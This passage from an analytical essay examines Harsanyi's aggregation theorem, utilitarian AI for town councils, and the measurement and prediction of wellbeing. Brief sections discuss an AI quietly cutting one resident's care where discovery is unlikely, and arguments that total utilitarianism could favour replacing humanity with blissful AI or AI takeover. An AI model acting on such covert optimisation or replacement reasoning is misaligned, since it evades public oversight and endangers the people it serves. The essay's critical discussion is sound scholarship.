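The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking. They also forbid reversing a preference between two options merely because each now comes with the same chance of some third thing. Any ranking that obeys them works as if each outcome had a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and the best lottery were the one with the highest expected number. Economists call the third condition a Pareto condition. Together, the three imply that the overall value of an outcome, W, has the form

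W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight aᵢ is positive.

A population of two shows why. Suppose Mara and her neighbour Ivo will each end up with a utility of either 0 or 1. In the first lottery, a coin decides which of them gets the 1. In the second, a coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Either way, Mara has a half chance of a 1, and so does Ivo. The lotteries are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Writing Mara's utility first, this means

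½W(1,0) + ½W(0,1) = ½W(1,1) + ½W(0,0)

If we set W(0,0) to zero, then W(1,1) = W(1,0) + W(0,1). The value of Mara and Ivo both having a 1 is the value of only Mara having it plus the value of only Ivo having it, with no bonus for equality.

An egalitarian may prefer the second lottery because it guarantees that Mara and Ivo end up equally well off, while the first guarantees that they don't, even though neither person's prospects are any better under the second. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake therefore has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition. Defenders of Harsanyi's argument can answer that preferring the second lottery does nothing for Mara or Ivo, and that morality should be about people rather than patterns of distribution. Anyone who accepts that answer has little reason left to reject adding up wellbeing across people.

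The condition is also less plausible when people disagree about the odds. If Mara and Ivo bet their savings against each other, each sure of winning, both favour the bet, although they can't both be right. Greaves cites a view on which we should defer to people about their own tastes but not about matters of fact. An AI system that relied on its own forecasts would follow that view and would sometimes reject what everybody wanted.

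### Equal weights and common units

The theorem gives a weighted sum but does not determine how large the weights are. Suppose option A gives Mara a utility of 6 and Ivo 3, while option B gives Mara 4 and Ivo 6. With equal weights, B wins by 10 to 9. If Mara counts double, A wins by 15 to 14. Both rankings satisfy all three conditions.

Harsanyi therefore added a fourth condition, symmetry, which requires treating different individuals equally. But equal weights treat Mara and Ivo equally only if their utilities are in the same units. Ivo's numbers represent how he ranks lotteries, and halving them all leaves that ranking unchanged. Yet if we halve them and keep the weights equal, A scores higher, by 7.5 to 7. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

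Harsanyi thought people compare different people's utilities all the time. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip decides who needs it most by imagining themselves in each other's place. This method can go wrong, as when someone who hates seafood tries to judge how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, looks for a firmer unit in the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. Counting these increases would give everyone a common scale, but it would also give more weight to people who notice finer differences, and it isn't obvious that they should have it.

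Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, derives a sum of welfare differently. He defines a person's welfare as whatever decisions affecting only that person ought to maximise. How much happiness or desire contributes to welfare is then an ethical question. So are comparisons between people, which express how much it matters to heal the sick or enrich the poor. On this approach, units of welfare are not simply there to be measured, and a planner has to make most of the moral judgements before adding them up.

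### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a more basic objection. Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of lotteries, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure how well people's lives go.

Suppose there is a true scale of wellbeing on which a bad life scores 0, a modest life 25 and a superb life 100. For Mara, a modest life for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the bad life and the superb one. Her utility for the modest life must then be halfway between her utilities for the other two, so her utilities could be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of the wellbeing scores. Ivo's are the same. In one outcome, both have modest lives. In another, Mara has the superb life and Ivo the bad one. Total utility is 10 in both outcomes, but total wellbeing is 50 in the first and 100 in the second. Harsanyi's formula therefore treats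 the outcomes as equally good, whereas a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing much prefers the second. In this case, Harsanyi has in effect proved prioritarianism, because his formula adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing.

Greaves replies that the example assumes a precise scale that may not exist. Before decision theory, people could say that a superb life was better than a modest one, but the word "wellbeing" probably didn't settle whether the modest life was a quarter of the way up the scale or halfway. On her account, Harsanyi gave the word a definite scale and showed that, on that scale, utilitarians were right to add up people's wellbeing. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen differently. They start from a utilitarian who already ranks riskless options by the sum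 of people's utilities, and prove that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum.

Neither reply helps a council that adds up survey answers. If Greaves is right, the council should instead add up numbers based on how good various risks are for people, and a resident who rates her life a 6 hasn't told the council anything about risk.

### Fair chances

Suppose the town has one dose of a medicine that would help Mara and Ivo equally. If giving it to Mara is as good as giving it to Ivo, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to Mara. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better, because it gives Ivo a fair chance. He was objecting to the theorem's second condition, which requires the overall ranking to obey the axioms of expected utility theory.

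One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different for Ivo from being passed over, so a planner can value the two outcomes differently and still obey the axioms. Hammond defends the theory against familiar criticisms by widening what counts as a consequence in this way. He also warns that planners who abandon the theory may revise their plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened. If the coin favours Mara, the council again has a choice between giving her the dose and tossing a coin, and if it always preferred the toss, it would never hand over the medicine.

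A system designed to reflect the reply would need a record of how each outcome came about and a value for fairness, which somebody would have to choose. Software that scores only the residents' final health would score the coin toss the same as a decision to give Mara the dose because her name came first on the list.

### Why officials might be utilitarians

People who find utilitarianism chilling in private life may still want it from a government. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), argues that its apparent vices become virtues in public office. A father should feed his own children before anyone else's, but an official who puts his own children first in a disaster relief programme is abusing his position. We also expect officials to weigh consequences, since a government that acts on feeling alone can do enormous damage.

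Goodin's second point is that officials know averages and totals but little about particular people. They can predict that a seat belt law will prevent far more deaths than it causes, but they can't tell which few drivers a belt will trap in a burning car. So if they are utilitarians at all, they have to choose general rules by their overall effects. He adds that people can plan around such rules more easily and apply them to themselves without constant enforcement.

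Officials must also be able to justify their policies to the people who live under them. Goodin thinks it is perverse for a government to impose burdensome practices that do nobody any good, and compares this to waging holy wars for gods the public no longer believes in. Citizens of any faith can recognise a policy's effects on people's welfare as a reason for or against it.

General, public rules also protect individuals from some of the horrors that critics attribute to utilitarianism. Hanging an innocent man might prevent a riot once, but a known policy of doing so would frighten everyone. It would also deter fewer criminals, because people who obeyed the law could be hanged too.

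An AI system could know much more about each person than Goodin's officials do. It might benefit a driver by predicting that a seat belt would do her more harm than good on one particular journey, and letting her take it off. But it might also work out which resident's home care the council could cut with the least effect on total wellbeing, perhaps because he has no family to complain. Officials who knew only averages could not have singled him out. If everybody receives different treatment anyway, his neighbours may never discover the cut, so the public alarm that counts against such decisions may never arise.

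Goodin argues against secret exceptions because a practice of keeping secrets is hard to hide and its discovery would destroy trust in all the rules, so even the first exception risks serious harm. This argument depends on how likely discovery is, and a system that tailors millions of decisions could make discovery less likely. His argument about predictable rules, however, doesn't depend on ignorance. A council could publish the rules its system must follow and forbid exceptions even where they would raise total wellbeing. Goodin's case therefore gives much stronger support to AI that helps officials choose public rules than to AI that separately optimises the treatment of each resident.

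### Could a machine be an ideal observer?

The fourth premise is attractive because a computer program, unlike a human official, has no friends or relatives to favor and doesn't get tired. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described a perfectly impartial judge, an "ideal observer" who knows every relevant fact, vividly imagines everyone's situation and has no personal stake in the result.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed an "artificial moral advisor" based on Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, as his observer is, but it would advise each user according to that user's own moral principles. If Mara thinks that promises matter more than results, the advisor would help her see what her promises require. Because the advisor would be impartial about the facts but take its values from the user, the proposal offers little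 support for the population aim and is closer to an assistant that helps people live by their own lights.

Having no self-interest also doesn't make a program fair. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It applied the same formula to everyone, using predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients with a given score were sicker than white patients with the same score.

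Designers can also introduce bias through the training method, since pooled ratings largely miss how strongly people feel. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a case in which the slight preference of 70 per cent of people overrides the strong preference of the other 30 per cent, however much this lowers average utility. Under certain assumptions about the data, standard training gives the least weight to people whose choices are most consistent, who are often those who care most. The paper cites Harsanyi in support of average utility as the goal, and by that standard the training fails to count people equally.

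In a simulation using digital stand-ins for real users, the alternative method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. But its mathematical guarantee requires preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average. In the example with the 30 per cent minority, preferences are not symmetric, and the method would still side with the majority because it follows whichever answer gets more than half the choices.

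Some kinds of favouritism are easier to find in a machine than in a housing officer. A council can run the same case through the machine twice with only the resident's name changed, and repeat this for thousands of cases, which it can't easily do with an officer. But the council needs access to the system and has to test for the right thing. Changing names, for example, would not have revealed the problem with using medical costs as a measure of need.

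### Separate persons and special ties

Mara accepts sore fingers today for a better performance next month, and both the loss and the gain are hers. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the difference between people. When programme X lowers the wellbeing of 100 residents to raise that of 900 others, nothing compensates the 100. Sen and Williams write that individuals matter no more in utilitarian sums than separate petrol tanks do in figures for national petrol consumption.

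The same worry applies to Harsanyi's observer. He treats 1,000 lives as 1,000 possible futures of his own, so it makes sense for him to risk a bad one for a good chance of a better one. But each resident has only one life, and the badly off already know which one they have.

Goodin replies that utilitarians treat each person as a distinct source of value and count each equally. He adds that most people benefit from resources in similar ways, and that an extra pound usually does less for someone who already has plenty. Maximising the total therefore tends to spread resources fairly evenly. This is a good reason to expect exploitation to be rare, but it does not protect the 100 when exploiting them raises the total.

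Another reply is that refusing to add up wellbeing across people also harms people. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, most people think it should go to the five, but someone who rejects all adding has trouble explaining why. It seems more plausible to allow some adding while limiting what a group can be made to lose, or giving extra weight to the worst off.

Utilitarian impartiality also extends to families. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies, gives the example of Paul Farmer, a physician who saw loving his daughter more than other children as a failure of empathy. According to the essay, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer admires him for this. Many people would see nothing wrong with Farmer loving his daughter more.

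Utilitarians usually reply that parents should look after their own children because children do better when particular adults are responsible for them. Goodin argues more generally that utilitarianism recommends assigning special duties if doing so produces better results. On this view, the father should feed his daughter because the arrangement works well for children overall. Critics think that her being his daughter should be reason enough. This objection is weaker against a council's software, which has no family. It matters more when an assistant advises a father about his own evening, and there the assistant's loyalty to him is also relevant.

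### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more wellbeing from any resource than a human being can. Suppose a loaf of bread gives a person 1 unit of wellbeing and gives the monster 100, however many loaves it has already eaten. A system that maximises total wellbeing would give the monster every loaf and let the people starve.

Goodin replies to such cases that moral intuitions developed for ordinary circumstances and may be unreliable in bizarre ones. Real people don't differ nearly so much in what they gain from bread. That is a reasonable answer for a town council, but it depends on facts about human beings, and engineers might one day build minds for which those facts don't hold.

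Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider this possibility in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". An AI Frontiers essay reports that they call such minds "super-beneficiaries" and argue that, in the long run, a world populated by them would have much more total wellbeing than one populated by life as we know it. According to the essay, the paper also describes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. The essay compares the human share to a terrarium.

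How well people would live depends on the total resources as well as the percentage they receive. If advanced technology multiplied the available resources by a million, 0.01 per cent of them would be 100 times what humanity has now. The essay's better objection is that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the human share. If something went wrong, a total utilitarian would have much less reason than most people to put human survival first.

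### Who belongs to the population

A council that adds up the ratings of 1,000 residents has decided to count only those residents, and nothing in the first premise justifies that limit. If equal wellbeing matters equally whoever has it, then animals count, and so would any AI system that could feel pleasure or pain. AI Frontiers accepts that there is no conclusive proof that current systems have such feelings, but says that experts now take the possibility seriously.

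*Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern for others leads naturally towards some controversial views, including that the best thing anyone can do, morally, may be to maximize the number of people who ever live. The theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it assumes a fixed population. The conclusion also requires the premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss of the same kind as failing to help one who exists.

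Utilitarians disagree about that premise. Harsanyi preferred to maximise average utility when the population can change, so he would see no merit in adding people whose lives were worse than average. But if digital minds were much happier than humans, replacing humans with them would raise the average as well as the total. Goodin's version of utilitarianism promotes the interests of people who actually exist, so it gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries for their own sake. Once they existed, though, their interests would presumably count, so the important decision would be whether to build them.

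AI Frontiers mainly argues that the total view could imply that we should replace humanity with blissful AI systems, and that people at AI companies who hold this view are therefore an "insider threat". The essay calls on the US government to block their influence once companies can automate more of their research.

Total utilitarianism gives no reason in principle against replacing humanity with AI systems if that would produce the most wellbeing. A utilitarian can reply that AI systems may feel nothing, in which case replacing humanity would destroy most of what makes life on Earth valuable and put nothing in its place. This doubt alone isn't enough, because even a 1 per cent chance of a million times more wellbeing has a very high expected value. The reply is stronger if it adds that people could study digital minds for a century and then decide, whereas extinction would be permanent.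 As long as waiting sacrifices little wellbeing by comparison, even someone who cares only about the total should want to keep humans alive and able to choose.

The essay's evidence about particular people is weak. It mainly discusses the connections that Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Amanda Askell, all of Anthropic, have to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These include a shared house and two marriages. The essay quotes none of them endorsing total utilitarianism, and it concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would support human extinction. It also says that effective altruists have preferentially hired fellow utilitarians at other AI companies and lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it names nobody at those companies and offers no evidence about hiring. Askell's published work counts against the essay's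 case, because she is the first named author of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which tells the model to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives.

The essay also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, but it presents no survey to support the figure. It also treats these people as utilitarians, although someone could expect AI to be more honest or more just than people without wanting to maximise pleasure. Its clearest quotation comes from Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", but the essay says he works at a think tank, not an AI company. It also quotes Tom Davidson, of the same think tank, who says a human takeover might be worse than an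 AI takeover. As the essay acknowledges, he was comparing AI control with rule by one person, not with democracy.

AI Frontiers suggests replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, which weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Under Eigenism, a mother may care more for her child than for a stranger, and humanity need not give way to AI. The theory fits private life better than public office. A town's AI system has no family or friends, and if it favored residents closely connected to the officials who run it, the other residents would rightly call it corrupt.

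## Whether data can measure and predict wellbeing well enough

Harsanyi's theorem gives a planner a way to combine people's wellbeing, but the planner still needs to measure it. Mara's example also assumed that a model's prediction about her was right. An AI system that uses data to raise wellbeing relies on four claims: people's survey answers track how well their lives are going, the same score represents the same level of wellbeing in different people, a model can predict the answers from other facts about people, and it can identify which of those facts cause wellbeing to change. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

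### What life-satisfaction answers measure

Because nobody can compare Mara's 6 with a true reading of her wellbeing, researchers check whether such answers match other things that ought to accompany wellbeing, such as how friends and relatives rate the person, or what the person does next. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) says that wellbeing answers correlate well with objective outcomes and generally predict future behaviour better than many other standard variables in social science. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) cites research in which people's satisfaction with their jobs, housing and health predicted whether they would later quit, with each point on the scale making a similar difference.

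Another check is to ask the same people again. Figures from Oparina and colleagues imply that roughly 60 per cent of the variation in answers is stable from one occasion to the next. The rest presumably includes passing moods and carelessness.

These checks show that the answers are informative about something people act on, but they can't settle which theory of wellbeing is right. Mara's 6 might come from dull afternoons, an unmet ambition or a habit of marking herself down. The choice between measuring feelings and life ratings also affects policy. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues, 2022) found that in American data, household income was among the most important predictors of how people rated their lives, but not of whether they had smiled, worried or felt angry the day before. A council that targeted residents' moods would therefore have less reason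 to raise their incomes than one that targeted their life ratings.

### Whether one person's 7 equals another's

For much of the twentieth century, economists doubted that anyone could compare different people's feelings. Their interest in subjective wellbeing began to return in the 1970s, according to a Happier Lives Institute report, *The comparability of subjective scales*. The doubts remain because averaging life-satisfaction scores requires several assumptions. According to Fabian et al. (2024), these include that the steps on the scale are equal, that different people use the scale in the same way, and that the way they use it doesn't change over time.

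Suppose three people live on North Street and all answer 6, while three people on South Street answer 4, 5 and 10. South Street has the higher average, 6.3. But suppose the steps from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 each cover twice as much wellbeing as any other step. If we leave 4 unchanged, 5 becomes 6, 6 becomes 8 and 10 becomes 12. North Street now has the higher average, 8 compared with 7.3, even though nobody has changed their answer and the order of the six residents is the same.

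Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that almost any comparison of average happiness can be reversed in this way. The comparison of the two streets can be reversed because which street has more low scores depends on the cut-off: South Street has more people at 4 or below, but North Street has more at 6 or below. In large surveys, the distributions of two groups nearly always cross like this.

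Researchers often get round the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Suppose group 1 has a mean of μ₁ and a variance of σ₁², and group 2 has a lower mean, μ₂, but a larger variance, σ₂². In the empirical appendix to the article, Bond and Lang (2018) stretch the upper part of the scale so that a group's average becomes

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

where c sets the amount of stretching. The variance now raises the average, so group 2 overtakes group 1 once c is greater than

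2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

The ranking reverses at c = 0.4 if the means are 0.6 and 0.5 and the variances are 0.5 and 1. Group 2's average would then be at about the 58th percentile of its own distribution. Average income in the United States is at the 74th percentile, so happiness would have to be much less skewed than income for the original ranking to hold. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller variance, stretching the lower part of the scale reverses the ranking instead, so only exactly equal variances rule out a reversal.

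Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. In one of them, the Easterlin paradox, Americans' average happiness did not rise as the country grew richer. Using surveys from 1973 to 2006, Bond and Lang found that differences in happiness between Americans also shrank as incomes rose. When they stretched the lower part of the scale enough, average happiness rose with income.

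In the main later reply, Kaiser and Lepinteur accept the mathematics and look at how people actually use scales. They measure how uneven a scale is with a number, C, which is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the largest value it could have. C is 0 when all the steps are the same size and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale.

They estimated C in four ways, with 1,268 people in the UK:

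- Half the participants answered an ordinary life-satisfaction question, and the other half answered one that told them to treat all the steps as equal. Comparing the two sets of answers gave a C of 0.105.
- Participants rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later gave their height in feet and inches. This gave 0.111.
- The same exercise with weight gave 0.151.
- Participants used sliders to show how they had understood the life-satisfaction scale. The average was 0.105, and 42 per cent said that their steps were equal.

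The four methods disagreed about which steps were larger, and height is not much like life satisfaction. Still, people's use of scales could be very uneven only if all four methods were wrong in the same direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore call a C below 0.15 plausible and a C above 0.3 unlikely.

They then re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 20 per cent of the results changed direction under at least one plausible rescaling, and about 60 per cent did when any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order was allowed. Most findings about whether something helps or hurts therefore hold under any plausible rescaling. Findings about how much it helps are much less secure. The effect of unemployment relative to that of income, for example, could vary tenfold under plausible rescalings. Officials need these ratios when they use surveys to put a monetary value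 on a gain in wellbeing.

The relative sizes of steps on the scale also matter to the town council. Programme X helps residents who rate their lives 7 but harms the badly off, who rate theirs 3, while Y helps only the badly off. If every step below 5 were 1.2 times as large as every step above it, X and Y would raise total wellbeing equally. This requires a C of only about 0.03. For X to lower total wellbeing, the lower steps would have to be more than 3.6 times as large, for a C of about 0.19, which is higher than any of the four estimates. The council can therefore be fairly confident that X raises total wellbeing, but not that it does so more than Y.

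Comparing medians avoids the problem, because rescaling never changes who is in the middle. North Street's median answer is above South Street's on any version of the scale. But a system that aimed to raise the town's median would have no reason to choose programme Y, which helps only people well below the middle. Another proposal is to use response times. People tend to answer faster when they are far from the boundary between two answers, so their speed gives some indication of where they stand within a category.

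One of Bond's concerns, reported in an article from Purdue University (2019), is that a single answer can cover a wide range of intensity. When Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to place themselves more precisely within the number they had chosen, the estimated effects of the personal characteristics in the study changed little.

People may also apply different standards when they rate their happiness. A survey with only three possible answers can't show whether men are happier than women or just call themselves happy more readily. Where surveys offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang could test the hypothesis that groups used the same standards, and they rejected that hypothesis every time. Their test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a skewed version of one, so some of the rejections could have occurred because happiness follows a different curve.

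Individual differences in how people rate their lives largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people, but differences between groups don't. If the town's badly-off residents have got used to hardship and rate their lives 5 when others would rate the same lives 3, the council will underestimate their need. Following the same people over time avoids this problem as long as their standards stay the same, but standards can change. Mara might rate her life 7 after giving up the cello because she had come to expect less of life.

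### Which measure to use

Even if the points on a wellbeing scale were evenly spaced, researchers would still have to decide what to ask about. *The Global Flourishing Study* follows more than 200,000 people in nationally representative samples from 22 countries and one territory, with five annual surveys planned. Its questions cover health, happiness, meaning, character, relationships, financial security and spiritual wellbeing.

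Tyler VanderWeele, a co-author of the study, describes its latest results in Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy*. People in richer countries tend to rate their lives higher overall and feel more financially secure, but they score lower than people in middle-income countries on relationship quality, meaning in life and concern for others. Within a country, though, people who are more financially secure tend to find more meaning in life. The top five countries for overall flourishing are Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland, and the bottom two are Japan and Turkey.

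An AI system looking for countries whose policies it could copy would choose different ones depending on which measure of wellbeing it was trying to raise. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, an analysis of 1.2 million people in 162 countries, ranks Indonesia 10th on flourishing but 89th on Cantril's ladder, which asks people to place their lives between the worst and best possible for them. Denmark ranks first on the ladder and 13th on flourishing. These gaps can't easily be explained by people in some countries tending to give high answers, since that would probably raise a country's score on both measures.

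Smaller choices about what to measure also affect the results. Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn’t everything* (2025) reports that Nigeria was in the study's first top five when researchers left out the financial questions, and that Poland replaced it when they included them. Even two general questions about a person's life are not interchangeable, as the title of *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* indicates. A single score can also hide differences. According to Mediafax's *Banii pot cumpăra fericirea*, a Romanian news report on another international survey, Denmark and Norway had the same average life satisfaction but different profiles across ten dimensions of wellbeing.

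VanderWeele says in Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* that "the question is no longer whether flourishing can be measured". That seems fair, but researchers can measure it in several reasonable ways, and who counts as doing well depends on which one they use.

A designer could decline to pick one measure. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions use objectives that sometimes leave two outcomes unranked. The town's system might then report that X and Y each beat doing nothing but that it cannot rank the two. Eckersley lists what a system could do next, such as asking for human supervision, choosing at random or doing nothing, and concedes that none is ideal. Still, telling a council that the ranking depends on the measure would be more useful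 than giving it a falsely precise ranking.

### Predicting one life and predicting an average

Mara's predicted 7 came from a model trained on other people's records. Oparina and colleagues tested how well such models work, using answers from more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the United States, collected between 2010 and 2018. They compared ordinary regression, which adds up a separate effect for each fact about a person, with machine-learning methods. The best of these was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can detect when the effect of one fact depends on another, for example if unemployment hurts more at some ages than at others.

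The researchers trained each model on 80 per cent of the respondents and tested it on the other 20 per cent. They first used a standard set of facts, including age, income, health, marriage and employment. Then, for a single wave of data, they added almost everything else in each survey, apart from other questions about wellbeing and mental health. The table gives the share of variation in people's ratings that each model explained. A model that predicted the average for everyone would score 0 per cent, and a perfect one would score 100.

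| Survey | Standard facts, regression | Standard facts, gradient boosting | All facts, regression | All facts, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 28% | 32% |
| UK | 13% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| United States | 12% | 14% | 27% | 28% |

Machine learning improved predictions, but less than having more facts about each person did. Oparina and colleagues conclude that such surveys can explain at most about 30 per cent of the variation in wellbeing. A study of students, *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning*, explained 33.6 per cent with 37 facts about each student and 31.2 per cent with only the best five.

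A model that explains 30 per cent of the variation in ladder scores can't predict one person's score very precisely. American answers have a standard deviation of 1.93 points, and the model reduces the typical error to 1.93 × √0.7, or about 1.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone with a predicted score of 7 has about a two-in-three chance of actually scoring between 5.4 and 8.6. The typical error is larger than the 1 point Mara would supposedly gain by giving up the cello.

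Averages are much easier to predict, because errors in different directions cancel out. For 1,000 people, the chance error in the average is about 1.6 ÷ √1000, or 0.05 points. That is small enough to detect large differences between towns, but the average gains from programmes X and Y differ by only 0.03 points. If researchers tried each programme on a separate group, they would need roughly 23,000 people per group for that difference to be twice its standard error, and the town has only 1,000 residents.

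Averaging also doesn't remove errors that most predictions share. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gave language models written descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models were more accurate in some countries than in others. If a model consistently underestimates satisfaction in one country, a larger sample from that country won't correct the error.

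Some published figures look much better than 30 per cent. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent, but for sorting people into categories, which is easier than predicting a rating. If nine people in ten are satisfied with their lives, a program that labels everyone satisfied is 90 per cent accurate even though it never identifies a dissatisfied person. The study's macro F1 score, which weights each category equally regardless of its size, is lower, at 73 per cent.

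An AI assistant might do better because it could learn much more about Mara from her messages, diary and years of conversation than a survey records. The 30 per cent limit applies to survey data, and adding facts roughly doubled the share of variation the models could explain. But if 40 per cent of the variation in answers doesn't persist until the next time someone asks, no amount of background information will predict it. The assistant would do best to ask Mara for her current rating.

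### Prediction and cause

Advising Mara requires knowing what would happen if she stopped playing, and a prediction from other people's records doesn't establish that. Suppose isolated people rate their lives 5 on average, everyone else averages 7, and practising an instrument has no effect on these ratings. If 80 per cent of people who practise for six hours a day are isolated, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't, the two groups average 5.4 and 6.6. A model with no information about isolation would predict a gain of 1.2 points from giving up the instrument, when the true gain is zero.

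Adding isolation to the model fixes this example but could give a wrong answer in another. If long practice makes people isolated, comparing only equally isolated people hides the harm that practice does by isolating them. The records alone may not show which comparison is right, so somebody has to know how practising and isolation affect each other.

Oparina and colleagues say they studied prediction, and they describe finding causes as a natural next step. To find which facts a model relied on, they shuffled one fact at a time among the respondents and measured how much worse the predictions became. This shows which facts help the model predict, but a council may not be able to change any of them. In Germany, for instance, worrying a lot and being patient were among the best predictors of life satisfaction.

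Their analysis of the same people over several years is even more discouraging for advice to individuals. Almost all the best predictors of someone's rating were long-run averages, such as their usual income, rather than changes from one year to the next. The main exception was whether health limited a person's activities. The models' predictions therefore relied mostly on differences between people, but Mara needs to know what happens when one person's life changes.

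A pattern in income data could easily lead to bad policy. Oparina and colleagues find that life satisfaction stops rising with household income above about £40,000 in the UK and €50,000 in Germany, after adjusting for household size, but they find no such limit in the United States. The American data could hide a limit, because they put everyone with at least $100,000 in one band. A British system might infer that extra money does nothing for people above about £40,000, even though the British pattern could arise partly because satisfied people have little room left on the scale to report an improvement.

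The surest way to find a cause is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets a programme first. Natural experiments, where an event changes people's circumstances almost at random, are often the next best. Kaiser and Lepinteur also find that results from natural experiments are substantially less likely to reverse when the scale is uneven. But both methods usually give an average effect. A programme that raises 60 per cent of people by 1 point and lowers the other 40 per cent by 1 point has an average benefit of 0.2 points. That average may be enough for a council that wants the highest total, but Mara can't tell from it which group she is in.

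The Global Flourishing Study can show what comes before a change in flourishing. VanderWeele told the Harvard Gazette that freedom to pursue what matters most to a person is among the strongest predictors of flourishing a year later, along with relationships, hope and optimism. If that freedom causes flourishing, a system that aims to raise wellbeing across a population has a good reason to help Mara with the cello. The order of events makes a causal link more plausible but doesn't prove it, because good health or a steady income could increase both freedom and flourishing.

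### Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction

A measure that works well in a survey can fail once a system tries to maximise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Ruan and colleagues list resistance to this failure among the aims of Return on Flourishing. Facebook's experience shows how the failure can happen on a large scale.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people they care about can be good for people's wellbeing, but that passively reading or watching may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Positive AI* notes that he also said publicly in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI.

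Facebook could not observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted what it could. In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring system in the Wall Street Journal, using internal company documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a photo of a friend's new baby with 40 likes and one long comment would score 70, while a political argument with five long comments and four angry emojis would score 170.

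According to the Journal, the company's own researchers warned that the change had made content on the platform angrier. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. The documents also showed that the company had been worried about a fall in comments and other activity before the change, so wellbeing was not its only motive. Employees proposed ways to reduce the harm, but Zuckerberg resisted extending one of them widely if it would significantly lower the count of meaningful interactions.

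Facebook replied that the world's divisions had been growing for decades before social media and that a change in ranking was not their source. An executive told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any such system, and that the company had a team to deal with them. In October 2021, the Washington Post reported that Facebook had cut the value of an angry emoji in its ranking formula to zero in 2020, and that users then saw less misinformation and less violent content but were no less active.

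Facebook's reply is reasonable about political division, and the documents don't show that the 2018 change lowered anyone's life satisfaction. They are much better evidence that the score no longer served its purpose. A long comment from a cousin may well be a sign of a good relationship, but after the change, publishers and political parties had a reason to provoke long comments from anyone. Training chatbots for users' approval creates a similar problem.

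Asking users about their lives would have given Facebook a better measure, but would not have been enough to steer the feed. *Positive AI* explains that designers first have to decide which parts of wellbeing matter for a particular product, and then work out whether the product or something else in users' lives caused a change. They also lack good methods for turning what a few users say in interviews into a measure that works for millions.

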